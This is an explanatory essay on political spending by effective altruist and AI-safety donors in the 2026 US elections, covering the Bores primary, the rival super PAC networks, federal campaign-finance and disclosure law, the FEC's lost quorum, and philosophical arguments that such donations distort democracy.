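# Effective altruist and AI-safety money in US elections, and whether it distorts democracy

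## Who the donors are and what distorting democracy could mean

Effective altruist and AI-safety donors are a small set of wealthy people, many from the technology industry, who fund charities, research groups and, increasingly, US election campaigns. In 2026 two rival networks of political committees, one favouring stricter AI regulation and the other backed by AI investors and executives, spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one Manhattan congressional candidate, Alex Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores, the state assemblyman behind New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary that June (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). To judge whether a few rich people with strong views about AI distort democracy when they spend like this, we need to know who they are and define "distort" in a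 way that can be checked against evidence.

### Effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, where money and work do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Effective altruists compare how much good different gifts do. Mosquito nets for sub-Saharan Africa became the standard example of a good buy because a net costs very little and may save a life. A gift to the hospital that treated one's own parent does badly by the same measure. MIT Technology Review's critical 2022 survey, *Inside effective altruism*, traces the movement's ethics to the utilitarian philosopher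 Peter Singer, and a second strand of its thought to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who studied threats to humanity's survival.

Bostrom's strand leads to AI safety, which is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Many effective altruists come to it through an argument called longtermism, which holds that future people matter morally, as people alive today do, and that there may be trillions of them. On this view, an event that ended humanity would be far worse than any disaster humanity could recover from, and work that made such an event even slightly less likely might do more good than mosquito nets by the movement's own measure. Anyone who also believes that an advanced AI system beyond human control could cause extinction will put AI safety near the top of the list. Critics dispute both the steps of the argument and its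 conclusion. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to decide that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at all kinds of tasks, while people are starving.

Effective altruism and AI safety overlap, but neither contains the other. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He adds that global health has received much more money for many years. Few people who worry about AI can have come to that view through effective altruism, since 63% of Americans put the risk of AI destroying humanity at moderate or higher in a *Politico* poll cited by Forlini.

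As a philosophy of giving, effective altruism (EA) naturally appeals to rich people. David Callahan, editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, described it to MIT Technology Review as an "off-the-shelf methodology" for donors who want to be sophisticated and data-driven. The movement also encouraged some members with the right talents to pursue "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid career in order to donate the proceeds. Adherents' wealth from AI was less planned. Many went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought the technology both promising and dangerous, and some of those companies then became enormously valuable.

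### The main givers

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, which he ran until 2025. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and published a short biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*, under that name. Since 2014 it has directed more than $8 billion to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the EA community itself, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The couple were also early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, though they have not named the nonprofit. The transfer addresses private gain but leaves open whether a charity that holds Anthropic shares has a reason to care how the company does.

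Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known practitioner of earning to give. He said he founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to build wealth and then redirect 99% of it. By June 2022 his FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments, including funding for an academic studying how to keep AI aligned with human aims. That year he also set up a political action committee that spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in a congressional primary in Oregon. FTX then collapsed, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The episode badly damaged effective altruism, and Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that its members have since learned not to rely too much on any one funder.

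Founders and staff of AI companies are the newest givers and may become the largest. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the pledges are not legally binding and that the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. About half the staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches donated shares at up to three for one. Hardly any of this wealth could have reached the 2026 elections. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November for much of theirs. Most of the wealth is also meant for charity rather than political spending.

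The political money from Anthropic and its people is smaller and more recent. In 2026 the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, on the condition, according to Sledge, that the money not go to elections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, separately gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours such safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates and names its donors.

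While OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding the campaign to defeat Bores, the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores's campaign and groups supporting him, according to Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*. Donors from outside the AI labs include Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's EA community. He has given to both Democrats and Republicans whom he considers open to taking AI risks seriously. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes him as one of several donors provoked into giving by the AI industry's own political spending.

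### What makes them a network

"Donor network" here means people and organisations with ties to EA or AI safety who fund overlapping causes and candidates. The term does not imply that they form a single organisation under central direction.

Donors and recipients share several institutions: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity evaluator GiveWell, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and an online forum where founders such as MacAskill and Ord have debated other users. They attend the same conferences, and the donors give to the same organizations. For example, in 2022 the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) together gave more than $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which was about to open a fund for longtermist causes. Some ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led a philanthropy that funds AI safety, now works at Anthropic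 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

A few large funders can also steer a field without giving orders. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review that a small number of key funders with "a very particular ideology" select, consciously or not, for ideas that resonate with them, and that researchers must speak that language to advance and win grants. If Kemp is right, the absence of a command structure is less reassuring, because people who depend on the same few funders may come to similar views without being told to.

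However, EA has no leader or spokesperson, and Robinson's centre supports the movement without directing it. Its members also disagree in public. In 2021, Kemp and his colleague Carla Zoe Cremer circulated a paper, "Democratizing Risk", in which they attacked the field's reliance on one techno-utopian outlook. The political donations do not follow a single party line either. A 2024 survey cited by Forlini found that 70% of effective altruists were left-leaning, yet Shultz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Brown turned to the Republicans while Anthropic was trying to win over the Trump administration, so the company's interests may explain the change better than any philosophy does.

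Giving to the same organisation is weak evidence, on its own, that donors are working together politically. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI-safety organisation in Berkeley, has received donations from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who co-founded Kemp's research centre, and from the foundation of the investor Peter Thiel. It would not be sensible to conclude from this that Thiel and Moskovitz belong to one political operation.

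Dario and Daniela Amodei both reject the effective altruist label. He has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement, and she told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) sets those denials beside a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026. The memo, written by a political adviser to President Trump, named both siblings among the people who "built" the EA network. The adviser wanted to make the movement look like a fringe cult, so the memo should be read with caution. But eNCA's report also describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days, and the siblings have a family connection to Karnofsky whether or not they accept the label.

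Whether a donor is an effective altruist matters less for judging political money than either side of that dispute supposes. Dario Amodei belongs in the donor network because he gave to a committee that other AI-safety donors also support. That does not make him an effective altruist, and it would be unfair to attribute to him every view found on an EA forum. The drawback of this looser definition is that it groups together people with quite different motives. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who is at most on the edge of the network, pledged about $3.5 million to support Bores and said that OpenAI's threats against candidates had prompted him to do so.

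The main political network on the AI-safety side is Public First, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart. It consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and three super PACs. Its rivals are Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose largest funders are the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman and his wife, and a separate set of super PACs funded by Meta. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* maps both sides. Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

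### Four tests of distortion

In the Bores race, both camps complained about money, but their complaints were different. Bores said the spending against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Leading the Future's complaint was about whose candidate Bores was and whether voters could tell. It called him bought and paid for, and one of its leaders attacked the "dark-money groups" behind him, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. If the two sides argue about distortion in general, each can answer a charge the other did not make, so it helps to apply four separate tests: outcome, policy, visibility and equality.

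**Outcome** concerns who wins. Money distorts the outcome if, for example, heavy advertising elects a candidate whom voters would have rejected had both sides been able to make their case. Changing the result is not enough to count as distortion, since all campaigning aims to do that, and an unknown candidate who wins because advertisements told voters something true and relevant has not obviously cheated anybody. Judging whether money distorted an outcome therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, and a view on whether the spending informed voters or drowned out the other side.

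**Policy** concerns what officials do or dare to say, whoever wins. On this test, it would be distortion if a legislator quietly dropped an AI bill after seeing what was spent against Bores. Eliosoff told Curi he donated because he did not want politicians to feel "like they can't say anything" because a deep-pocketed opponent would go after them. Such effects are hard to document, since there is no vote to count on a bill that nobody introduces. AI-safety donors' money might also make a politician reluctant to say that the danger is overstated.

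**Visibility** concerns whether voters know who is paying. A voter who looks up the sponsor of an advertisement may find only the name of a nonprofit, not the people who fund it. Public First Action and Build American AI, which has links to Leading the Future, are both nonprofits that need not publish their donors, so the rival camps are open to the same criticism on this point.

**Equality** concerns whether influence is fairly shared. When an executive can give $1 million and a schoolteacher in the same district can spare $50, the executive has far more influence even though each has one vote. MIT Technology Review raised a form of this objection to earning to give, asking why the wealthy should get to decide where funds go. The objection applies to nearly every large donor in American politics. That does not answer it, but it does mean that the objection by itself does not distinguish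 this network from other large donors.

A donor who passes one test by doing no damage of that kind may still fail the others. A donor who backed only losing candidates, through groups that conceal the source of their money, would distort no outcomes but would keep voters from knowing who paid. Amodei's $1 million gift is on the public record under his name, but almost no voter could match it. Flynn lost his primary to Andrea Salinas, a more experienced Democrat, so Bankman-Fried's $11 million did not buy that seat. But it did let one man's fortune make Flynn a serious presence in the race, though few locals had heard of him and he had voted in two of the previous 30 elections.

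The tests can also give different answers in the Bores case. Micah Lasher, who beat him, had supported the same AI law, and Carson told Brown and colleagues before the vote, "We win either way." If Carson was right, the result will make little difference to how the district's next representative votes on AI. But a state legislator elsewhere who is deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill might remember mainly that Bores wrote New York's law, had millions of dollars spent against him and lost.

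## The law on campaign money, political nonprofits and foundations

US federal law lets a rich person give a candidate very little but spend almost without limit to support them. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried could give Carrick Flynn's campaign no more than $2,900 for the Oregon primary, yet the committee he set up could spend $11 million supporting Flynn. The caps come from the Federal Election Campaign Act, which Congress tightened in 1974 after the Watergate scandal and which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers. Courts have read the First Amendment as protecting the freedom to spend.

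### Gifts to candidates, parties and PACs

Donations made directly to a candidate's campaign are called hard money. According to the FEC's *Contribution limits*, an individual could give each federal candidate $3,500 per election in 2025–26. Primary and general elections count separately, so the usual maximum is $7,000. A candidate who loses the primary has 60 days to deal with money given for the general election, normally by refunding it. Donated goods and services count toward the limit at their market price. In 2014, the Supreme Court struck down the ceiling on a donor's combined gifts in *McCutcheon v. FEC*, so a donor can now give $7,000 to each of any number of candidates.

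Parties can accept more. Each national party committee can accept up to $44,300 a year from one person, plus up to $132,900 a year for each of its special accounts, which pay for things like headquarters buildings and legal disputes. A party's state and local committees can together accept up to $10,000 a year from one person. An ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects money and passes it to candidates, can accept up to $5,000 a year from each donor.

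Companies may not give to candidates. The law firm Skadden (2019) notes that super PACs are the only federal committees to which a corporation may contribute. A company may run its own PAC, but the PAC's money must come from voluntary gifts, mainly from the company's managers and shareholders. Once that PAC has enough donors and supports enough candidates, it can give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. A super PAC may take any sum from a person, company or union, but it may not give money to candidates.

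### Why courts allow caps on gifts but not on spending

Congress's 1974 law capped both what people gave to campaigns and what they spent independently. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the caps on gifts and struck down those on spending. It reasoned that a gift is a general sign of support, which a cap limits only slightly, whereas a cap on spending directly reduces the amount of political speech. It also reasoned that a large gift can buy a favour, while an advertisement run without consulting the candidate is less likely to, because it is worth less to the candidate and may even do harm.

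The government had also argued that caps would make influence more equal. The Court rejected this, calling the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen others' voices "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". For a time it accepted a related argument. In Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce (1990) it upheld a ban on election spending by companies because of the "corrosive and distorting effects of immense aggregations of wealth". This is the closest American constitutional law has come to recognising distortion as a harm in itself.

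In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Supreme Court overruled Austin by five votes to four. A nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, and federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts close to an election. The majority held that the government may not silence a speaker for being a corporation, and that independent expenditures do not give rise to corruption or its appearance. An independent expenditure is spending that urges a vote for or against a candidate and is not coordinated with a campaign. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens argued that selling access to an official differs only in degree from selling a vote. Eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules in the case.

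Super PACs followed within months. SpeechNow.org, a group that planned to spend only independently, challenged the $5,000 cap on gifts to it. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously in its favour, reasoning that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that does nothing else. The Supreme Court has never reviewed that decision. The inference has a gap, because a donor and an official can strike a bargain over the gift itself, even if neither controls the advertisements. In 2023 a jury convicted Larry Householder, a former speaker of the Ohio House, over a scheme in which an energy company paid about $60 million to a nonprofit he controlled and got a bailout law.

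The Supreme Court set out the current doctrine in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (*NRSC v. FEC*, 2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that limits can serve only one purpose, preventing "dollars for political favors" or the appearance of such a trade. Influence, access and gratitude do not justify a limit. Of the four tests of distortion, Congress may therefore cap money only under one narrow part of the policy test, the purchase of an official act. It may also require disclosure, which serves visibility, but it may not cap money because it swings a race or because few people can match it.

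### Nonprofits, charities and foundations

Donors who want to influence politics without supporting a candidate outright, or without giving their names, can use organisations exempt from income tax. The most useful to them is the 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit, such as Public First Action, that may do some election work. Such a group must exist primarily to promote social welfare, and campaigning for candidates does not count towards that. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has never fixed a percentage, but many lawyers advise clients to keep campaign spending below half of the total. Lobbying for the group's cause has no such limit, so a group focused on AI can spend all its money lobbying for an AI bill.

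A charity under section 501(c)(3) can offer donors a tax deduction but may not support or oppose any candidate. Lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its work, though most charities can choose to follow a numerical scale instead. Under that scale, a charity that spends $500,000 a year may spend $100,000 of it on lobbying. The permitted share falls as the charity's spending grows, and the scale caps lobbying at $1 million a year.

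Private foundations, which are usually funded by one family, face the tightest rules. Section 4945 of the tax code imposes a 20% tax on whatever a foundation spends on lobbying or on influencing an election, and a further 100% if it does not undo the spending. A foundation may pay for nonpartisan research on a policy question, even if the research reaches a firm conclusion. It may also make a general grant to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. Charitable money can therefore greatly influence what officials read about AI without being spent on campaigns.

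### What voters can look up, and when

Super PACs and other political committees must list everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year, with the donor's employer and occupation. The FEC publishes the list on its website, but some gifts made shortly before an election are not disclosed until after it. The FEC's *General election report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties (2026)* set 22 October as the deadline for a report covering gifts up to 14 October. The next report, covering 15 October to 23 November, was due on 3 December. A donor who gave a super PAC $5 million on 15 October could therefore stay unnamed until a month after the election. The same can happen in primaries. A committee that reports monthly files by the 20th of the following month, so a gift made on 1 June may not become public until 20 July, after any June primary.

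Spending reaches the public record much faster. Under the FEC's *Independent expenditures* rules, a PAC must report within 48 hours once its independent spending on a race reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These reports show the amount, the candidate and whether the money was spent for or against them, but not who funded the PAC. In the closing weeks, a candidate's campaign must disclose any gift of $1,000 or more within 48 hours, according to the FEC's *Last-minute disclosure periods begin* (2020). Super PACs have no such duty, even for a $1 million gift.

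Groups that are not political committees, including most 501(c)(4)s, follow the same timetable for reporting their independent spending, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers* and its companion page on 24-hour reports. How many of their donors they must name has been disputed for years. The FEC used to require only the names of people who had given for the specific advertisement in the report, so groups named almost nobody. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down that rule because it required less disclosure than the statute. Groups must now name donors who gave more than $200 to influence federal elections, but they still don't have to name donors who give for their general work.

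Congress created a category called electioneering communications to cover advertisements that mention a candidate but never ask for a vote. It applies to broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that name a federal candidate, reach the candidate's voters and run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. According to the FEC's *Electioneering communications periods*, anyone who spends more than $10,000 a year on them must report within 24 hours. For the election of 3 November 2026, the window opened on 4 September. A nonprofit could run a television campaign on 1 September attacking a senator's record on AI and file nothing with the FEC, if it worked alone and the advertisements did not amount to a call to vote. Online video is not covered on any date. Even inside the window, according to the advocacy group Alliance for Justice, a nonprofit names only donors who gave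 $1,000 or more "for the purpose of furthering" such advertisements, so a donor can avoid being named by not mentioning advertisements.

A 501(c)(4) reports its income and political spending in an annual tax return, filed months after the year ends and sometimes nearly a year after. The public version omits donors' names, and since 2020 the IRS has not collected them either. Public charities also keep their donors private, though they report the names of large donors to the IRS. Private foundations must publish their grants and the names of their large donors.

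The FEC can also act against nonprofits that behave like campaign committees. Under Buckley, a group whose major purpose is electing candidates must register as a political committee and disclose its finances. The FEC needs an investigation and the votes of four commissioners to decide which groups meet that test.

### Straw donors, coordination and federal contractors

A straw donor is someone who gives another person's money under their own name. The practice is a crime, and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues at FTX pleaded guilty to conspiracies involving it. If the sum exceeds $10,000 in a year, any criminal fine must be at least three times that sum. The ban also covers gifts to super PACs, so a shell company that only passes on its owner's money breaks the law. A 501(c)(4) that raises money for general purposes and later gives some of it to a super PAC usually acts legally, because the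 money became its own and it chose where to send it. Proving a violation requires evidence of what the donor and the nonprofit said to each other.

If an outside spender coordinates with a campaign, its spending counts as a donation to the campaign and is capped. The FEC's definition of coordination, which the Supreme Court quoted in NRSC v. FEC, covers spending that a candidate requests or suggests, or that the spender plans with the candidate. In practice, the rule still allows campaigns to help outside groups in several ways. A campaign may post its preferred messages and footage on a public website, where a super PAC can find them. Candidates may attend a super PAC's fundraising events and ask donors for up to $5,000 on its behalf. In 2024 the FEC also allowed campaigns and outside groups to plan door-to-door canvassing together. The rule does stop a candidate's staff from commissioning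 a super PAC's television advertisements, which would be the simplest way around the donation cap.

Companies and individuals with federal contracts may not contribute to candidates, parties or committees, including super PACs, from the start of negotiations until the work is finished. The ban covers AI companies that sell to the government, but not executives and staff who use their own money, so Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei may fund super PACs whatever contracts their companies hold. It also does not cover a company's gift to a 501(c)(4) for work unrelated to elections. Anthropic gave to Public First Action on the condition that the money not be used for elections, and whatever the company's reasons, that condition would also keep a contractor from breaking the ban. Foreign nationals may not spend money on any US election unless they are permanent residents.

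### How a donor could spend $10 million

Suppose an engineer has sold her shares in an AI company, has an income of $10 million in 2026 and wants to use an equal sum on AI policy by every legal route. She supports 20 congressional candidates, each of whom has a primary and a general election. She could divide the money like this:

| Route | Amount | Cap | Tax treatment | What a voter can look up |
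|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates | $140,000 | $7,000 each | No deduction | Her name, employer, date and amount |
| One national party committee | $44,300 | $44,300 a year | No deduction | The same |
| Her former employer's PAC | $5,000 | $5,000 a year | No deduction | The same |
| Advertisements she buys herself | $500,000 | None if independent | No deduction | Her name and spending, within one or two days |
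| Super PAC | $4,000,000 | None | No deduction | Her name, possibly after the election |
| 501(c)(4) | $3,000,000 | None on the gift; part may go to elections | No deduction, no gift tax | The group's total spending, usually not her name |
| Public charity | $1,310,700 | None on the gift; no campaigning, limited lobbying | Deductible | The charity's accounts, not her name |
| Her own foundation | $1,000,000 | None on the gift; no campaigning or lobbying | Deductible | Her name and every grant |

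The caps apply to less than 2% of her money. The roughly $7.7 million she spends on political gifts and advertisements does not reduce her taxes. The $2.3 million for charity would cut her federal income tax by roughly $790,000 under the rules that took effect in 2026. Those rules limit the benefit for top earners to 35 cents per dollar and exclude the first part of a donor's giving, up to 0.5% of income.

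If the nonprofit spends $1 million of her gift on independent advertisements, a voter who searches the FEC's database will find the nonprofit's name and probably not hers. If it gives that $1 million to a super PAC, the super PAC will list the nonprofit as its donor. Dark money is election spending whose original source voters cannot see, and giving through a nonprofit is one of the most common ways to produce it. Her own $500,000 of advertisements is exempt from the $3,500 cap on contributions only if she plans it independently of the candidates. If she agreed on the script with a candidate's staff, the whole sum would count as a contribution, more than 140 times the cap.

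The tax changes if she gives shares instead of cash, as founders of AI companies might. Suppose she bought shares for $100,000 that are now worth $3 million. Giving them to a super PAC counts as a sale under section 84 of the tax code, and she would owe about $690,000 in federal tax on the gain. Giving them to a 501(c)(4) triggers no such tax. If the nonprofit sells them, it owes 21% on its investment income or its election spending, whichever is smaller, so it would owe about $210,000 on $1 million of election spending. For a donor whose wealth is mostly unsold shares, the total tax is therefore lower if she gives through the nonprofit, which keeps her name private, than through the super PAC, which discloses it.

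### The position in December 2026

In NRSC v. FEC, decided 6–3 on 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the caps on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, opening another route for money through the parties. The 2026 caps ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for House candidates and from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for Senate candidates. Kavanaugh held that other safeguards were enough, chiefly disclosure and the earmarking rule, which treats a gift to a party as a gift to a candidate if the donor directs it to that candidate.

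In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan described a joint fundraising committee formed by a candidate, the national party and 50 state parties. One donor can write it a single cheque for $551,300, made up of $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties typically send their shares on to the national party, which can now use the money to pay for the candidate's pollsters, rent and advertising. By her count, the cheque is about 80 times what the donor may give the candidate directly. The majority replied that the party, not the donor, decides where the money goes, and that most states already let parties coordinate freely without any sign of resulting corruption. The states' experience is relevant, but corruption could go unseen because both sides of a corrupt deal try to hide it.

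The ruling changes little for donors as large as the AI networks, because half a million dollars is small compared with what a super PAC may accept. Kavanaugh presented it partly as a way to help parties catch up with outside groups. PACs raised $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle, while parties raised $2.7 billion. A footnote leaves the limits on coordination by outside groups unchanged, but Kagan remarked that anyone who follows the Court's recent decisions "might reasonably beware".

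The Court's reasoning depends on somebody enforcing the remaining rules. Kavanaugh accepted that enforcement might be weak but treated this as a problem for the executive branch, not a reason to restrict speech. When he wrote that, the FEC had been unable to bring a case for over a year. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to open an investigation, issue an advisory opinion or approve a penalty. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Another resignation left only two commissioners, both Democrats. In October 2026, CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that the FEC had no power to enforce the law in what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record.

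By December the backlog had passed 300 enforcement matters, and about a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. FEC staff kept publishing reports and flagging missing data throughout, but the agency could not punish a false or late filing. The Justice Department could still prosecute deliberate violations. Private complainants could sue the FEC for failing to act, a slow process that can end in a suit against the alleged violator.

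The Senate Rules Committee approved two Republican nominees to the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote on 1 December, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December, and Greenwood thought confirmation likely. Issue One, a campaign group, welcomed the return of a "referee" in a statement issued before the vote, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026). Confirmation would give the FEC four commissioners, the minimum for a quorum. Since every significant action needs four votes, any one of the two Republicans and two Democrats could block a case. People often complained about partisan deadlock at the FEC even when all its seats were full.

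Maine has made the most direct attempt to cap gifts to super PACs. In November 2024, about three-quarters of its voters approved a $5,000 annual limit on what one donor may give a committee for independent spending. Two conservative committees sued, and in July 2025 a federal magistrate judge blocked the law, largely on SpeechNow's reasoning. The federal appeals court in Boston heard the appeal on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). Press coverage up to early December shows no ruling.

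Maine's defenders include the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who discussed the hearing in *If not now, when?* (2026). They mainly argue that SpeechNow's reasoning has a gap, because Citizens United concerned spending, while a cap on gifts targets the moment when a donor and an official could make a deal. Householder's conviction shows that such deals happen through outside groups. But the Supreme Court has become harder to persuade. In NRSC v. FEC, the six-justice majority referred in passing to outside groups' "right to receive and spend unlimited money," citing SpeechNow. The remark did not decide anything about super PACs, since no party had asked the Court to rule on them. Earlier efforts made little headway. St. Petersburg, Florida, passed a local cap in 2017, and in 2020 the Court declined to hear a challenge to SpeechNow from Representative Ted Lieu and others.

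If the Boston court upheld Maine's cap, it would contradict the Washington court, and the Supreme Court would probably have to resolve the conflict. Until then, the cap could apply only to Maine's state elections. Federal law governs races for Congress, so the AI networks could keep spending on those races as before.

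## The case that the donors distort democracy

The Supreme Court has refused to treat unequal influence as a reason to limit money in politics. That settles what Congress may do about large donors, but not whether their influence does harm. Those who think it does include political philosophers, campaign-finance lawyers, Trump administration officials and some effective altruists. They object to different things, so a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

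### Wealth should not buy a larger say

More than a century ago Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, told senators that the Rockefeller Foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations". Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, revived the objection in his 2018 book *Just Giving*. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, made a related case in 2022. Applied to AI donors, the argument runs:

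1. Citizens of a democracy should have an equal opportunity to influence the decisions that affect them all.
2. How to govern AI is such a decision.
3. Large gifts give a few donors far more influence over it than other citizens have, and nobody can vote those donors out.
4. Large gifts therefore damage democracy, even if the donors mean well and the results are good.

Reich's main concern is accountability. A company that sells bad products loses customers, and an official who makes bad policy can lose an election. But there is "no way to unelect Bill and Melinda Gates", he wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, and the people best placed to criticise a foundation have a reason not to, because they usually want its grants.

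Saunders-Hastings gave the example of the Gates Foundation in a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022). The foundation offered money to states applying for federal education grants if they could show that they shared its priorities for school reform. Nobody was selfish or corrupt, since the states wanted the money for schools, but a rich donor had gained leverage over a policy that voters were supposed to control. She thinks this closely resembles a campaign gift made in the expectation that the official will agree with the donor, except that people are less likely to notice the philanthropic version.

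Reich defends foundations because officials who face elections avoid long, risky experiments, while a foundation can pay for work that may take decades to prove useful. If the work succeeds, government can take it over, as American towns took over the libraries that Andrew Carnegie paid for. Early AI-safety grants fit this defence well. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*), years before most legislators took an interest in the subject. However, Reich's defence requires that the public be free to reject the result. He describes a foundation's project as auditioning for adoption by government, but a donor who also pays to elect the officials who decide on adoption is influencing that decision as well. By his standard, the network's research grants are much easier to defend than its super PACs.

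His complaint about tax, by contrast, applies to the network's research grants but not to its campaign advertisements, because political gifts earn no deduction. A deduction makes the public pay part of each charitable gift, and a larger part when the donor is richer. At 2017 rates, a $1,000 gift to a food bank cost a donor in the top bracket $610 and a median earner $850, if the median earner could deduct it at all.

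In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works for tighter campaign-finance rules, applies the equality argument to the 2026 elections. It adds the causal claim that outside money can decide who is able to mount a serious campaign, who wins and which bills the winner supports, drowning out ordinary people's concerns. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed the building of AI data centres in their area. The group wants stricter disclosure, real independence between campaigns and outside groups, and ultimately to overturn the legal framework that permits unlimited spending.

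The report treats Anthropic and OpenAI as one industry, which has given over $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates" who share its views. That description does not fit Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, which the company barred from use in elections. The equality objection can still apply, since paying to shape public debate is also a form of influence few people can afford, but the claim about buying seats cannot.

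Reich's argument relies only on the equality test. The Center's also relies on the outcome and policy tests, which makes it easier to check and refute. If heavily funded candidates usually lost, or officials would have voted the same way without the donations, the Center's argument would be weaker. Reich's would not, because he objects to unequal opportunity whatever its results. His third premise would be weaker if money beyond a certain level bought almost no extra influence, because a donor with 10,000 times a teacher's budget might then have only slightly more influence than the teacher.

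The equality argument counts against every large donor. The Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry with crypto, oil and pharmaceutical companies. In May 2026 it filed a complaint accusing two super PACs in the Leading the Future network, rivals of the AI-safety donors, of using shell companies to hide how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The Nation (2026), a left-wing magazine, attacked the super PACs linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta together, calling their contest "a for-profit pissing match between Big Tech billionaires".

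Anyone who uses the argument against effective altruists must therefore also accept it against donors they like. Saunders-Hastings extends it even to small donors when they are not the people their gifts affect. A San Francisco engineer who gives $3,500 to a Manhattan candidate is a borderline case, because the candidate, if elected, would not represent her but would vote on AI laws that apply to her.

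### Rule by a method the public never adopted

Another argument applies to effective altruists more than to most rich donors, because it concerns how they choose their causes. On this view, a small group of similar people is deciding which dangers deserve society's attention, using effective altruism's method of comparing the expected good of each option, with future people included. Most citizens have never adopted this method, and money lets the group act on its answers without persuading them first. As a result, the argument goes, society's priorities move towards ones the public did not choose.

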